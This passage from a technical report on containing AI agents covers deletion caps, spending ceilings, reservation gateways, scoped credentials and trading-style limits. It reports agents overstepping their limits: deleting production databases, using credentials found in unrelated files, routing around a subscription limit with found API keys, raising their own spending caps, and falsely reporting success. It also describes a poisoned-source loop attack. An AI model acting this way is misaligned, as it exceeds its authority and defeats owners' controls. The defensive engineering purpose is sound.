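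Atlassian blocked bulk deletions of sites straight away. It also committed to "soft deletion", which makes data inaccessible but erases it only after a waiting period. By November 2022, Atlassian had reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions and was preparing to add a delay to deletions of whole sites.

### When one object is worth everything

A cap on the number of objects changed gives little protection when one object holds most of the value. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, lost a production database in this way on 26 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes his use of Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems. Terraform lists the systems it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform found no existing systems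 and began to create duplicates.

He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from his old computer that contained the original state file, which included his live course platform. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the current state file with the old one, and ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the loss to a small mistake in setting up the new laptop.

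The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers, along with the automatic backups. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

A cap on rows would not have applied, because Terraform removed the whole database without issuing a command to delete rows. A cap on the number of systems could have worked, because Terraform can list what it will destroy before it starts, and a wrapper program could refuse any list with more than five entries. But the list of duplicates was also long, so the same cap would have blocked the proper clean-up, and Grigorev might well have raised it. A cap of five would also have allowed the agent to delete the database if it were the only entry on the list.

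The right cap on database deletions here is zero. Grigorev has since set that cap by turning on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud. Someone can still turn off this protection with an explicit command, so he also no longer lets agents run Terraform.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database to an even smaller operation. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent deleted the database and its backups in a single call, causing a 30-hour outage. The call removed one storage volume, so any cap that allowed the agent to delete even one volume would have permitted it.

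A delay would have given the company time to undo the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for the cloud provider Railway, explains that customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds. The agent used the API, where deletion was immediate. Railway recovered the data and has extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Keeping backups in a separate account would also have protected them from the agent.

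Caps on reading have the same weakness, because a single line can contain a password. The PocketOS agent found its credential in a file unrelated to its task, according to the founder's account in The Daily WTF. The company had created the credential to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed the deletion of live data. A limit of 1,000 rows per export, or even one file per hour, would not have stopped the agent from reading it. The company would have needed to store the credential where the agent couldn't read it, or use one that worked only for web addresses.

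## Runaway loops and hard spending ceilings

Even an agent that changes no records can run up a large bill, because its owner pays for every call to the AI model. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text (unrelated to the permits in a token bucket). An agent stuck in a loop keeps adding to the bill until someone notices or a limit stops it.

### How a loop starts

Many loops start with a failed call. When a tool returns an error, the model often changes the request a little and tries again. If the fault is in the data, no version of the request will work. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent reconciling a financial company's accounts that came across a corrupted null value (an empty field). The tool that formatted the record failed, and the agent kept trying to repair it, making over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour and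 running up about $50,000 in charges. The account is third-hand, since Churchill relies on press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. The figures work out to about $3 a call, which is high for an ordinary model call, so the total may include other charges.

A loop can also start when a goal has no test for when the work is done. An agent told to "keep improving this report" has no reason to stop, unlike one told to answer five questions. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes asking OpenAI's programming agent Codex to revive an ambitious project, then not checking on it while travelling because of a poor connection. The agent reviewed the same data over and over. Codex's later explanation was that it had taken the prompt "too literally", although a model's explanation of its own behaviour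 is weak evidence of the cause.

A research agent may keep running because its sources lead to ever more reading. Forcepoint, a data security company, simulated an attack in which a poisoned source gave a research agent an ever-growing list of related topics. The agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10 when it had no limits, SC Media reports. It made one call and spent $0.02 after Forcepoint added a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics and a circuit breaker.

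The contrast is less impressive than it looks because Forcepoint, a vendor, chose the numbers for its own demonstration. It priced each call at $0.02 and cut off the unprotected run at 500 calls, so a different cut-off would have given a different ratio. The source was simulated, and Forcepoint had not seen this attack in practice. The demonstration's limits may also be too tight for real work, since a research agent can do very little research in one call.

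### Why the cost grows faster than the loop

An AI model keeps no memory of its own from one call to the next, so the software around it typically resends the whole conversation at every turn, including earlier tool results. If each turn adds c tokens, the model reads c tokens on turn 1, 2c on turn 2 and n × c on turn n. The total over n turns is

c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1)/2

At 2,000 tokens a turn, a loop of 100 turns uses 10.1 million input tokens, although the conversation itself is only 200,000 tokens long. A loop of 200 turns uses 40.2 million, about four times as many.

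Caching lowers the price of this repetition. The provider stores the part of the conversation that it has already processed and charges less to use it again. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, puts Anthropic's price for cached input at a tenth of the normal price. If only the new tokens in each turn cost the full price, the bill equals that of

c × (n + 0.1 × n(n − 1)/2)

full-price tokens, or 1.19 million for the same 100 turns. The table uses a price of $2.50 per million input tokens, which Khan gives for OpenAI's older model GPT-4o, and applies the same cache discount. It leaves out the model's answers and any fee for storing the cache.

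| Turns | Input tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.28 | $0.07 |
| 50 | 2,550,000 | $6.38 | $0.86 |
| 100 | 10,100,000 | $25.25 | $2.98 |
| 200 | 40,200,000 | $100.50 | $10.95 |

Even with caching, doubling the length of a long loop nearly quadruples its cost. The caching discount disappears if the cache expires between calls or if the software changes text near the start of the conversation.

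According to SC Media, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of AI security risks includes an example in which the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. If each turn added the same amount of text, the cost would rise only about 100-fold rather than 500-fold, so the example presumably assumes that later turns add more.

The growth slows once the conversation fills the model's context window, the most text it can accept at once. The software then has to summarise or drop older material, so each further turn costs about the same as the last. Until that point, cutting the maximum from 100 turns to 50 reduces the worst-case cost without caching by about three quarters.

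### Recorded overruns

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for building or running agents, looking for reports of overspending with terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, 110 met at least one of three conditions: they reported a loss of money or a jump in tokens, described how the fault arose, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the wider problem. The 110 entries include 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to 2026. The other 47 are supporting entries, made up of 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a missing budget feature and five borderline cases.

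Khan then grouped all 110 entries by cause:

| Cause | Entries | Project families affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to other agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

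The individual losses are mostly small compared with the bills reported in the press. The largest was about $2,150. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the program got stuck in a loop while compacting the conversation, a step meant to keep the context small. In another case, a single picture encoded as text took up 254,201 tokens.

A second person coded the entries independently. The two coders' agreement on the type of entry (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement or feature request) had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the causes in the table was only moderate, at 0.44. Many cases fit more than one row. For example, a program that ignores the setting that turns retries off has both a retry loop and an ignored setting. The figure of 63 is also less reliable than the kappa of 0.84 might suggest,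 because Khan sorted the confirmed overruns separately from the four labels that the coders compared.

The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having budget settings or complaints about cost. As a check, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects, without filtering for budget problems, and found qualifying entries in 12 of them, though only one person coded those entries. Khan didn't count the agents that ran without trouble in either sample.

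Maintainers often fixed a reported fault within a day or two. Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but issue trackers would rarely contain one, because a user whose budget limit worked has little reason to file a complaint.

### Alerts and ceilings

A spending alert notifies someone when costs pass a threshold but, unlike a hard ceiling, doesn't stop the agent. In *Gemini CLI and absurd bills*, an unverified complaint about Google's programming agent, a user describes receiving an email one morning at 80% of a $100 alert and another that afternoon at 150%. The month's bill came to more than $600, including $394 for a single prompt.

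Cloud billing delays the alert. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud logs record a request to start a server or call a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. For anyone who watches only the bill, the detection time Td in the damage bound is therefore at least a day. An alert on the request comes much sooner, although someone still has to act on it.

This delay mattered in May 2026, when an operator used an agent to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that a small rented server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the work. The agent instead rented five machines from Amazon, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. The bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours. Amazon later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked the hobbyist community for donations.

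Several ordinary controls were missing. InfoQ traces the bill to one credential that could rent servers without restriction and had no spending limit. Nobody had to approve the rentals. At a steady pace of $272 an hour, spending would have passed $100 after 22 minutes, but an alert based on day-old billing data would have arrived only after all $6,500 had been spent. A rule against renting large servers would have blocked the agent's first request, and InfoQ recommends such rules for accounts that agents use.

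A limit on the agent's model calls might not have helped, because rented servers keep costing money after the agent stops. Five servers of that size would normally cost a few hundred dollars a day, so other charges probably made up most of the total. A spending ceiling therefore has to cover everything that can be bought with the credential, and each rental needs an automatic end date.

Much larger figures rest on weaker evidence. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays an Axios report that an unnamed company spent about $500 million on Claude after failing to set usage limits for its employees. Fortune (2026) gives the same sum for a month of uncapped AI spending but attributes it to Amazon. Both accounts are second-hand and describe use by a whole workforce, not a single runaway agent.

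Prepaid credit caps spending only if it doesn't refill automatically. Albergotti had never limited how often Codex could add $5 to the account, and OpenAI charged the card more than 20 times on some days. The charges totaled just under $500, and there was no refund.

A setting labelled "limit" may not stop spending either. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, another user's account, describes a Codex agent that ran out of its subscription allowance in July 2026. The agent had a "keep going until done" goal and access to a file of keys, so it wrote a program that called the paid service directly. The program made 1,917 requests in one day, which cost roughly $453. The July bill was $812.47, although the user had set a $600 limit for the organisation. A company can test a ceiling by setting it to a dollar or two and checking that calls fail.

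Someone also has to be responsible for the alerts. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, says in SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for each key, user and team, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* These make it easier to find the agent responsible, and they keep one loop from using up everyone's allowance.

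### Reserving the cost before the call

A gateway that only adds up costs after each call can still let an agent exceed its spending ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is $20 and the agent has spent $19.40. The total is below the ceiling, so the gateway allows another call. If that call costs $0.75, the agent will have spent $20.15.

A reservation prevents this by setting aside the most that a call could cost before the call begins. For a single agent with ceiling B, amount spent S and amount reserved R, the gateway does the following:

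1. It calculates e, the highest likely cost of the next call, from the length of the input, the maximum length of the answer and the provider's prices.
2. It refuses the call if S + R + e is greater than B.
3. Otherwise, it adds e to R and makes the call.
4. When it learns the true cost c, it subtracts e from R and adds c to S.

In the example, $19.40 + $0.75 is more than $20, so the gateway refuses the call. Spending can't exceed the ceiling B as long as no call costs more than its estimate, because the gateway admits a call only if its full estimate e fits within B, and replacing e with a smaller actual cost c can only lower the total.

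The gateway must check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step, as it does when it takes a permit from a token bucket. The provider may still charge for calls that time out or break off halfway, so the safe choice is to keep the money reserved until the gateway can establish the cost.

Khan compared a program that works this way with five existing controls on a task that made the agent retry repeatedly. Three of the controls limited the number of steps or turns, and two counted dollars after each call. With a ceiling of $0.02, all five overspent in each of their 30 runs, and the reservation program never did. The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they amount to little more than one observation for each control. A separate test with varying randomness provides stronger evidence, because the program never exceeded the ceiling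 or wrongly refused a call in 160 runs.

Step limits did badly because the cost of a step varies widely between models and tasks. In a test with an even lower spending ceiling, they let spending reach roughly 14 times that ceiling. A step limit can still end a loop, but the owner has to work out the cost of the most expensive possible step to know the most that 20 steps could cost.

Khan's program is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that uses the same budget twice. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did equally well with the same estimates. The compiler's check is useful when several agents draw on one budget at the same time.

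### How much to reserve

The gateway doesn't know the exact cost in advance, because the provider's software determines how text divides into tokens and the model determines how long the answer is. Khan measured three ways of making the estimate:

| Estimate based on | Amount reserved compared with true cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text, with a fixed safety margin | 6.20 times on average, 2.51 times at the median | Negligible |
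| Length of the text, with an adaptive margin | 2.11 times at the median | Negligible |
| A direct count of the tokens | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.94 to 1.75 seconds |

The direct count is nearly exact but would add 1.5 to 3 minutes of delay over 100 turns. The cruder methods add no noticeable delay but hold more money in reserve. Khan calculates that with a fixed margin, a company running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 would have to reserve about $3,000 a day to cover $500 of spending. The excess matters most for a company that pays in advance.

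High estimates also cause false trips near the ceiling. When Khan added the program to Rig, a framework for building agents, and set a ceiling of $0.05, the agent completed 22 of 40 tasks for $0.0404 before the gateway began refusing calls. The remaining $0.0096 could have paid for about five more tasks at the average price, but the gateway was reserving more than five times what each task cost. For a single agent, the unused money is always less than one reservation, so the waste would hardly matter with a ceiling of $20 and reservations of a cent.

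The guarantee fails when a call can cost more than its estimate. Reasoning models produce hidden text before they answer, and customers pay for it. Khan reports that this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that the maximum answer length in a request doesn't always limit it. Suppose the gateway reserves $0.01, enough for a 1,000-token answer at $10 per million tokens. If the model also produces 50,000 hidden tokens, the output costs $0.51. The gateway can fix this by using the provider's limit on reasoning, where it has one, and including that limit in the estimate. If the provider's maximum covers both the hidden and the visible text, the guarantee holds again.

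The calculation also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half the true usage. Of these, 666 went over the ceiling, and the average overspend across all 1,000 was 13.9%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Checking the true bill after every third call reduced that average to 23%. This check requires the true bill to be available during the session, so cloud billing data that arrives a day late would be no use.

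### A budget for each part of a task

A single ceiling lets an agent spend the whole budget on the first step that goes wrong. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each one its own token budget. The agent receives each budget only once and can't get another by retrying, restarting or changing its plan. Because an agent may report success when nothing has changed, a subtask counts as complete only when the controlling software has checked the result in the company's records, such as the status of an order.

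The controlling software sets the budgets from normal runs of similar tasks. It starts from the 95th percentile of demand, adjusts for cases in which that figure proved too low, and adds a 2% margin. Demand includes the full reservation the gateway has to make for a subtask's last call, even if the call uses fewer tokens. If the earlier calls used 40,000 tokens and the last one reserves 30,000 but uses 12,000, the subtask uses 52,000 tokens in total but needs a budget of 70,000.

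When a subtask ends, the software replaces its conversation with a short summary of facts for the next subtask, which limits how much the context grows. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, ten separate subtasks of ten turns each would use 1.1 million input tokens plus the summaries, compared with 10.1 million for one conversation of 100 turns.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service, and compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the new controls. Without an attack, it made little difference. With Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The attacks then planted extra text in the conversation, returned very large tool results, or faked timeouts. At their strongest, they had these effects on the same model:

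| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens per task with the defence | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four blocks of 128 KiB added to the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One tool result enlarged by 512 KiB | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The defence saved 77% of tokens against large tool results. A simple limit on the size of a tool result might have achieved much of that alone. The defence includes such a limit, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the other agent had none of the defence's controls. Against false timeouts, the defence saved only 5%. Four errors are also a mild test of a runaway loop, since even the unprotected agent used only about a fifth more tokens than usual. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the savings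 followed a similar pattern, but the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the unprotected one under all three attacks at their highest intensity.

Chen and colleagues also kept back 10% of the total budget as a recovery reserve that is never refilled. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the software can rebuild a clean conversation from verified facts and try again, up to three times in the whole task. Under attack, the defended agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the reserve, depending on the type of attack, but only 21% to 31% without it, because the budgets then stopped the customer's task along with the attack.

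## Where the limit is enforced and who can raise it

A company can set the same limit, such as 100 refunds per task, in the agent's prompt, in the program that runs the agent, at a gateway, on the agent's credential, or in the payment system itself.

| Place | What it can count | What it cannot see | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing by itself, since the model has to keep count | Other agents, and often the agent's own true usage | The model miscounts, forgets or ignores the limit |
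| The agent's own program | Steps, tokens and money in one run | Other runs, and calls made by other programs | The agent changes the settings or starts again with a new count |
| Gateway | Every request that passes through it, from any agent | Requests that take another route | Another credential works without the gateway, or the counter is down |
| Credential | Fixed conditions, such as an expiry date or a maximum payment | What the agent has spent with other credentials | Someone issues too many, or gives one too much power |
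| Service acted upon | The payments and changes it carries out, by any route | Actions at other services | The service has no suitable limit, or the agent can change it |

### A limit in the prompt

If an agent's prompt contains the instruction "Issue no more than 100 refunds", nothing in the agent's loop stops the 101st. If the model outputs another refund request, the program sends it and the payment system pays. The instruction makes that request less likely, but bounding the damage requires a limit that the agent cannot exceed. The model may lose count in a long conversation, or the software may drop the instruction when it summarises older material. A customer's email could also contain text telling the agent that the limit no longer applies.

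Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a countdown of the tokens it has left for a task. Anthropic calls this budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because Claude may exceed it when stopping halfway would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate setting strictly limits the length of each response, but not the total across a loop of requests.

The countdown also differs from the bill, because it counts each token only once, however often the software resends the conversation.

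### How well models ration a budget they can see

A visible budget could still help an agent use its allowance sensibly. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models divide one budget among six problems. They used 300 problems each from mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. In each contest, the model saw three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one all at once.

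In one setting, the model answered without tools and had a budget of output tokens. In the other, it worked as an agent that could run programs, with a budget of actions and a reminder of how many remained. The budget was either 20% or 80% of the same model's average use without a limit.

Wang and colleagues also ran each problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels. From these runs they calculated which division of the contest budget would have produced the most correct answers. The main comparison covers six of the eight models they tested, in 72 combinations of model, field, setting and budget. The best division beat the model's own division in 71 combinations and tied in one.

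These are the average numbers of correct answers, out of six, for agents solving programming problems:

| Model | Own division, 20% budget | Best division, 20% budget | Own division, 80% budget | Best division, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
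| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

A model that divided its budget well in one field could do so badly in another. GPT-5.5 divided the 20% budget almost optimally in programming, but in abstract reasoning it solved 1.80 problems when 4.92 were possible.

Under the tight budget, four of the six models missed problems mainly because they had used up the budget on other problems. This accounted for 95% of Hy-3's misses and 66% of GPT-5.5's. With the larger budget, four models missed problems most often because they gave up after partial progress. In the setting without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was random.

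The best division is a demanding standard because it relies on hindsight and benefits from lucky results in the same runs that measured success. A simpler comparison is an even split, which beat the model's own division for three or four of the six models without tools and with the 80% budget (the paper gives both figures). But this comparison is also generous to the even split, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of the separate runs succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

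Wang and colleagues then tested a rule on three models that required the agent to try every problem before taking a second paid step on any of them. The rule raised DeepSeek's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 but lowered GLM's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04.

This evidence doesn't show whether a model would obey a budget, because the software enforced it by cutting off the output or blocking further actions. It does suggest that an agent may use a strict limit badly. A refund agent could use up its quota on the first few customers in the queue and leave nothing for the rest. Separate budgets for each part of a task reduce that risk.

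### A limit in the agent's own program

The program that runs the agent's loop can keep an accurate count because it handles every model and tool call in the loop. Docker's *Budget* describes a limit of this kind, which stops a run once it crosses a ceiling on money, tokens or working time. A run has no ceilings by default, so users have to set each one.

This is a good defence against retry loops, but it covers only one run, so 20 copies of the refund agent with a quota of 100 each can issue 2,000 refunds. The program also can't count calls the agent makes by other means, as the Codex agent did after its subscription allowance ran out. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit the limit or restart the program with a new count.

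### One request through a gateway

A gateway runs apart from the agent, so the agent can't edit its code or its counters. Suppose the refund agent requests a $60 refund. The gateway handles the request in five steps:

1. **Identify the caller.** The gateway checks the agent's credential and reads its identity from there. It ignores any name that the agent writes in the request, because the agent could write a different one next time.
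2. **Look up the limits.** Several can apply to the same request, such as one for this agent, one for the refund tool and one for all agents together.
3. **Count.** In one indivisible step, the gateway checks every counter, takes a permit from each and reserves $60. If any counter has no room, it takes nothing from the others.
4. **Forward or refuse.** If there is room, the gateway adds the payment system's credential, which the agent never sees, and an idempotency key. Otherwise, it tells the agent whether to wait, stop or ask a person.
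5. **Record.** The gateway logs the caller, the amount, the decision and the result. If the payment system doesn't reply, the $60 stays reserved until the gateway finds out whether the refund went through.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, has a gateway of this kind. The gateway gained rate limits on 6 August 2026, according to Kamino's *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* (2026). According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, customers choose how to group requests, for example by caller or by tool, and set a rate for each group. A request must pass every limit that applies to it.

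Setting a group's rate to zero blocks it completely, but the change can take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway. In that time, an agent issuing two refunds a second could pay out another $12,000, while one already limited to 10 refunds a minute could pay out only $1,000. The stopping time Ts in the damage bound should include this delay.

AWS's *Rate limit metrics* lists only limits per second and per minute. A limit of 10 refunds a minute still allows 14,400 a day, so these limits can't stop a slow loop that stays under them. Limits on AI tokens are less exact than limits on requests. The gateway estimates the input tokens before each call but can count the full usage only afterwards, so an agent can briefly exceed the limit.

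For longer periods, AgentCore has rules that can count an agent's actions or add up amounts over as much as 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. A company could use one to refuse any refund that would take total refunds above $20,000. However, the count covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new identifier starts a new count, so software outside the agent should choose the identifier.

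Timing can also weaken these rules. AgentCore records an action's result only when the action finishes, so a rule that adds up completed refunds would miss any still in progress. Several refunds sent together could each fit within the remaining limit but exceed it in total. AWS advises customers to wait for one result before sending a request that depends on it, but a faulty agent might not wait. A counter that reserves the money before each refund starts avoids this problem.

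### Closing the other routes

A gateway protects the payment system only if no credential outside the gateway works on that system. A gateway would not have stopped the PocketOS agent if the credential the agent found had still worked without going through the gateway. The company has to keep the working credentials at the gateway, cancel any older copies and block network routes that bypass the gateway. It can test this by trying to issue a one-cent refund directly from the agent's machine, which should fail.

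GitHub designed its system for software projects on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't (*Under the hood*, 2026). The agent runs in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and no secret keys. One separate program holds the key to the AI model, and another holds the keys to the agent's tools.

The agent can read the project but can't change it. To open a pull request (a proposed change to the code), it must add a request to a list. After the agent exits, separate software checks the list, removes secrets and unwanted links, and applies a limit, such as three pull requests per run. A job with write permission then makes the remaining changes.

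With this separation, even an agent under an attacker's control can't make the fourth change itself. The drawback is that the agent doesn't see the results of its changes while it is working. That is acceptable for overnight work on code, but a refund agent usually has to tell the customer straight away whether the refund went through.

A limit of three pull requests per run also doesn't cap the number of runs. GitHub lets a project limit how often each user can start a run. With a limit of five runs an hour, a user's agents could open at most 15 pull requests an hour. By default, this limit exempts everyone with permission to change the project, so the project's owners have to remove the exemption for the limit to cover those people.

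### When the counter is down

A gateway that can't reach its counter must either admit requests without counting them or refuse them. AgentCore admits them by default. It does the same when it can't determine which group a request belongs to. AWS therefore warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone for security.

Admitting requests while the counter is down makes sense when the limit exists to keep traffic flowing, because a short fault in the counter shouldn't take down the whole service. It is dangerous when the limit exists to contain damage. At two refunds a second, a ten-minute outage could cost $240,000. A runaway agent may also cause the outage by flooding the gateway and overloading the counter.

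GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) takes the opposite approach and requires the system to reject an operation after an error, on the grounds that "Proceeding with degraded security is worse than failing." But refusing every operation during an outage is a false trip for every customer waiting for a refund.

A company can decide separately for each type of action whether the gateway should allow it while the shared counter is down. The gateway might allow order lookups but refuse refunds and deletions. It could also keep a small emergency allowance on each of its servers. If four servers may each admit five refunds of up to $200 during an outage, the agent can pay out at most $4,000 before all refunds stop. The servers must not refill that allowance until the shared counter is working again.

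### Limits that a credential can carry

A credential can carry any limit that a service can check from the credential and the request alone. The service enforces an expiry date by comparing it with the clock, and a maximum payment by comparing it with the amount requested. The credential can also name the permitted merchant, currency or type of action. The issuer signs these terms so that the service can detect any change to them.

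For a single-use credential, the issuer only has to remember whether someone has already used it. A limit of 10 refunds a minute or $20,000 a day needs a counter shared by every service that checks the credential. The credential doesn't change when the agent uses it, so without that counter, two services checking it separately would each allow the full $20,000.

Credential expiry limits the damage even if nobody notices a fault. With a burst allowance of 20 and a rate of 10 a minute, a credential that lasts 15 minutes allows at most 170 refunds, or $34,000. Automatic renewal would remove this protection.

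Stripe, the payments company, lets agents make purchases through its digital wallet, Link. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the agent asks Link for permission to make a purchase and gives the user some context. If the user approves, the agent receives a single-use card or payment token. Link can restrict both by amount, currency and merchant, and the agent never sees the user's real card details.

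The most an agent can lose this way is the number of credentials it receives multiplied by the amount on each, so ten $200 cards put $2,000 at risk. At launch, the user had to approve every card. This limits the number of cards, but a user whose agent buys often could tire of the requests and start approving them without checking. Stripe plans to let users set spending limits and decide when an agent can buy without asking. Link would then need to keep a running total across all the cards, because each card's limit applies only to spending on that card.

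Restricting a card doesn't ensure that a purchase is sensible. A card limited to $200 and one airline would still pay for a ticket to the wrong city.

### Limits at the service itself

A limit is hardest to bypass when the service that carries out the action enforces it, because every request has to reach that service. A payment system that refuses refunds above $200 will refuse them whether the request comes through the gateway, is made with a forgotten credential or comes from another agent. The service also has access to the true amount, which an agent can get wrong, as Lobstar Wilde did when it gave away all its tokens.

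AI providers can limit spending on their own models in the same way. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a spending cap that Anthropic's platform applies to an agent's session, including any sub-agents. The platform checks the total between requests, so the last request can exceed the cap. In the demonstration, an agent capped at $0.10 stopped at $0.12. The cap covers only the cost of using the model, so it would not have prevented the $6,531 bill for rented servers.

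A service that looks like the final one may be a gateway to another. Circle, which runs wallets for the digital dollar USDC, limits how much an agent can move per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets no limit, the agent can move 100 USDC a month. If the agent authorises another party to withdraw money later, Circle immediately counts the full authorised amount against the limits.

Circle's limits don't control the blockchain, the public ledger where the money is held. A party that already has permission to withdraw can do so without going through Circle, so an owner who sets a cap also needs to cancel old permissions.

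For most companies, it is best to enforce limits in several of these places. The payment system can reject any refund above $200, while the gateway enforces the rate and the quota. A short-lived credential that works only for refunds prevents the agent from accessing anything else. The prompt can then include the number of refunds remaining to help the agent plan, and a miscount by the model does no harm because the gateway still enforces the quota.

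### Who can raise the cap

A strict limit gives little protection if the agent can change it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale found in *I-HITL* (2026) that nine of ten models raised their own wallet's spending cap in at least one of 20 runs.

Approval for a higher cap must therefore not depend on anything the agent can reach, including any account, device, file or program it can use. The agent may still ask for a higher cap and explain why it needs one. US market rules similarly require stockbrokers to keep control of the limits on clients that trade through them.

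Settings files need the same protection. GitHub's specification lists tampering with them as a threat and gives the example of changing a maximum of 1 to −1, which means no limit. The system computes a fingerprint of the settings when the owner prepares the agent's workflow and checks it later to detect changes. This works only if the agent can't produce a new fingerprint that matches its changes.

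The agent also must not have access to the keys that manage its limit. On Anthropic's platform, one call with the right key can raise a session's cap or remove it permanently, and the agent then resumes work without further instructions. In Avilla's demonstration, raising the cap from $0.10 to $5 let the agent finish its report for $1.83, so the original cap had stopped useful work. An agent stuck in a loop would also have resumed, so whoever approves a raise should first check what the agent did with its existing allowance.

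Lowering a cap can be much easier than raising one. A monitoring program or any member of staff could be allowed to lower a cap, because the worst result is that the agent is stopped when nothing is wrong.

The power to raise a cap should itself be limited. AgentCore, for example, doesn't let customers set a rate above AWS's maximum. A company could let a duty manager raise the refund quota from 100 to 200 and require the finance director's approval for anything higher. The manager's increase would double the largest possible loss to $40,000. Increases for planned work should also expire automatically.

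An agent that can start a new session, request another credential or reset a counter can get another full quota without changing the cap. A refund agent with a quota of 100 that can launch two copies of itself, each with the same quota, effectively has a quota of 300. The company should require the same independent approval for these powers as for raising the cap.

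## Pre-trade limits on trading firms and the Knight Capital failure

A share-trading program can send thousands of orders a second, too many for a person to review, so brokers run automatic checks on orders before they reach the exchange. US rules have required these checks since 2011. In 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute software fault. Knight had limits, but they were not connected to the software that sent its orders.

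### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

A pre-trade risk check is a test that an order must pass before it leaves the broker. Suppose a program wants to buy 500 shares at $40. The broker's software compares the price with the current market price, and the size with a maximum number of shares and a maximum value. It looks for identical recent orders, in case this one is a duplicate. It also checks the firm's total exposure:

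value of positions held + value of orders outstanding + value of this order ≤ exposure cap

The software rejects an order that fails any test. Outstanding orders count towards the total because they can still turn into trades, just as reservations count towards an agent's spending ceiling.

Firms also use message limits, which are rate limits on requests to place, change or cancel orders. A kill switch cancels all of a firm's waiting orders at once. Many exchanges do the same automatically when a firm's connection drops, because the firm can no longer cancel the orders itself. Cancelling waiting orders doesn't reverse completed trades.

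### The US and EU rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

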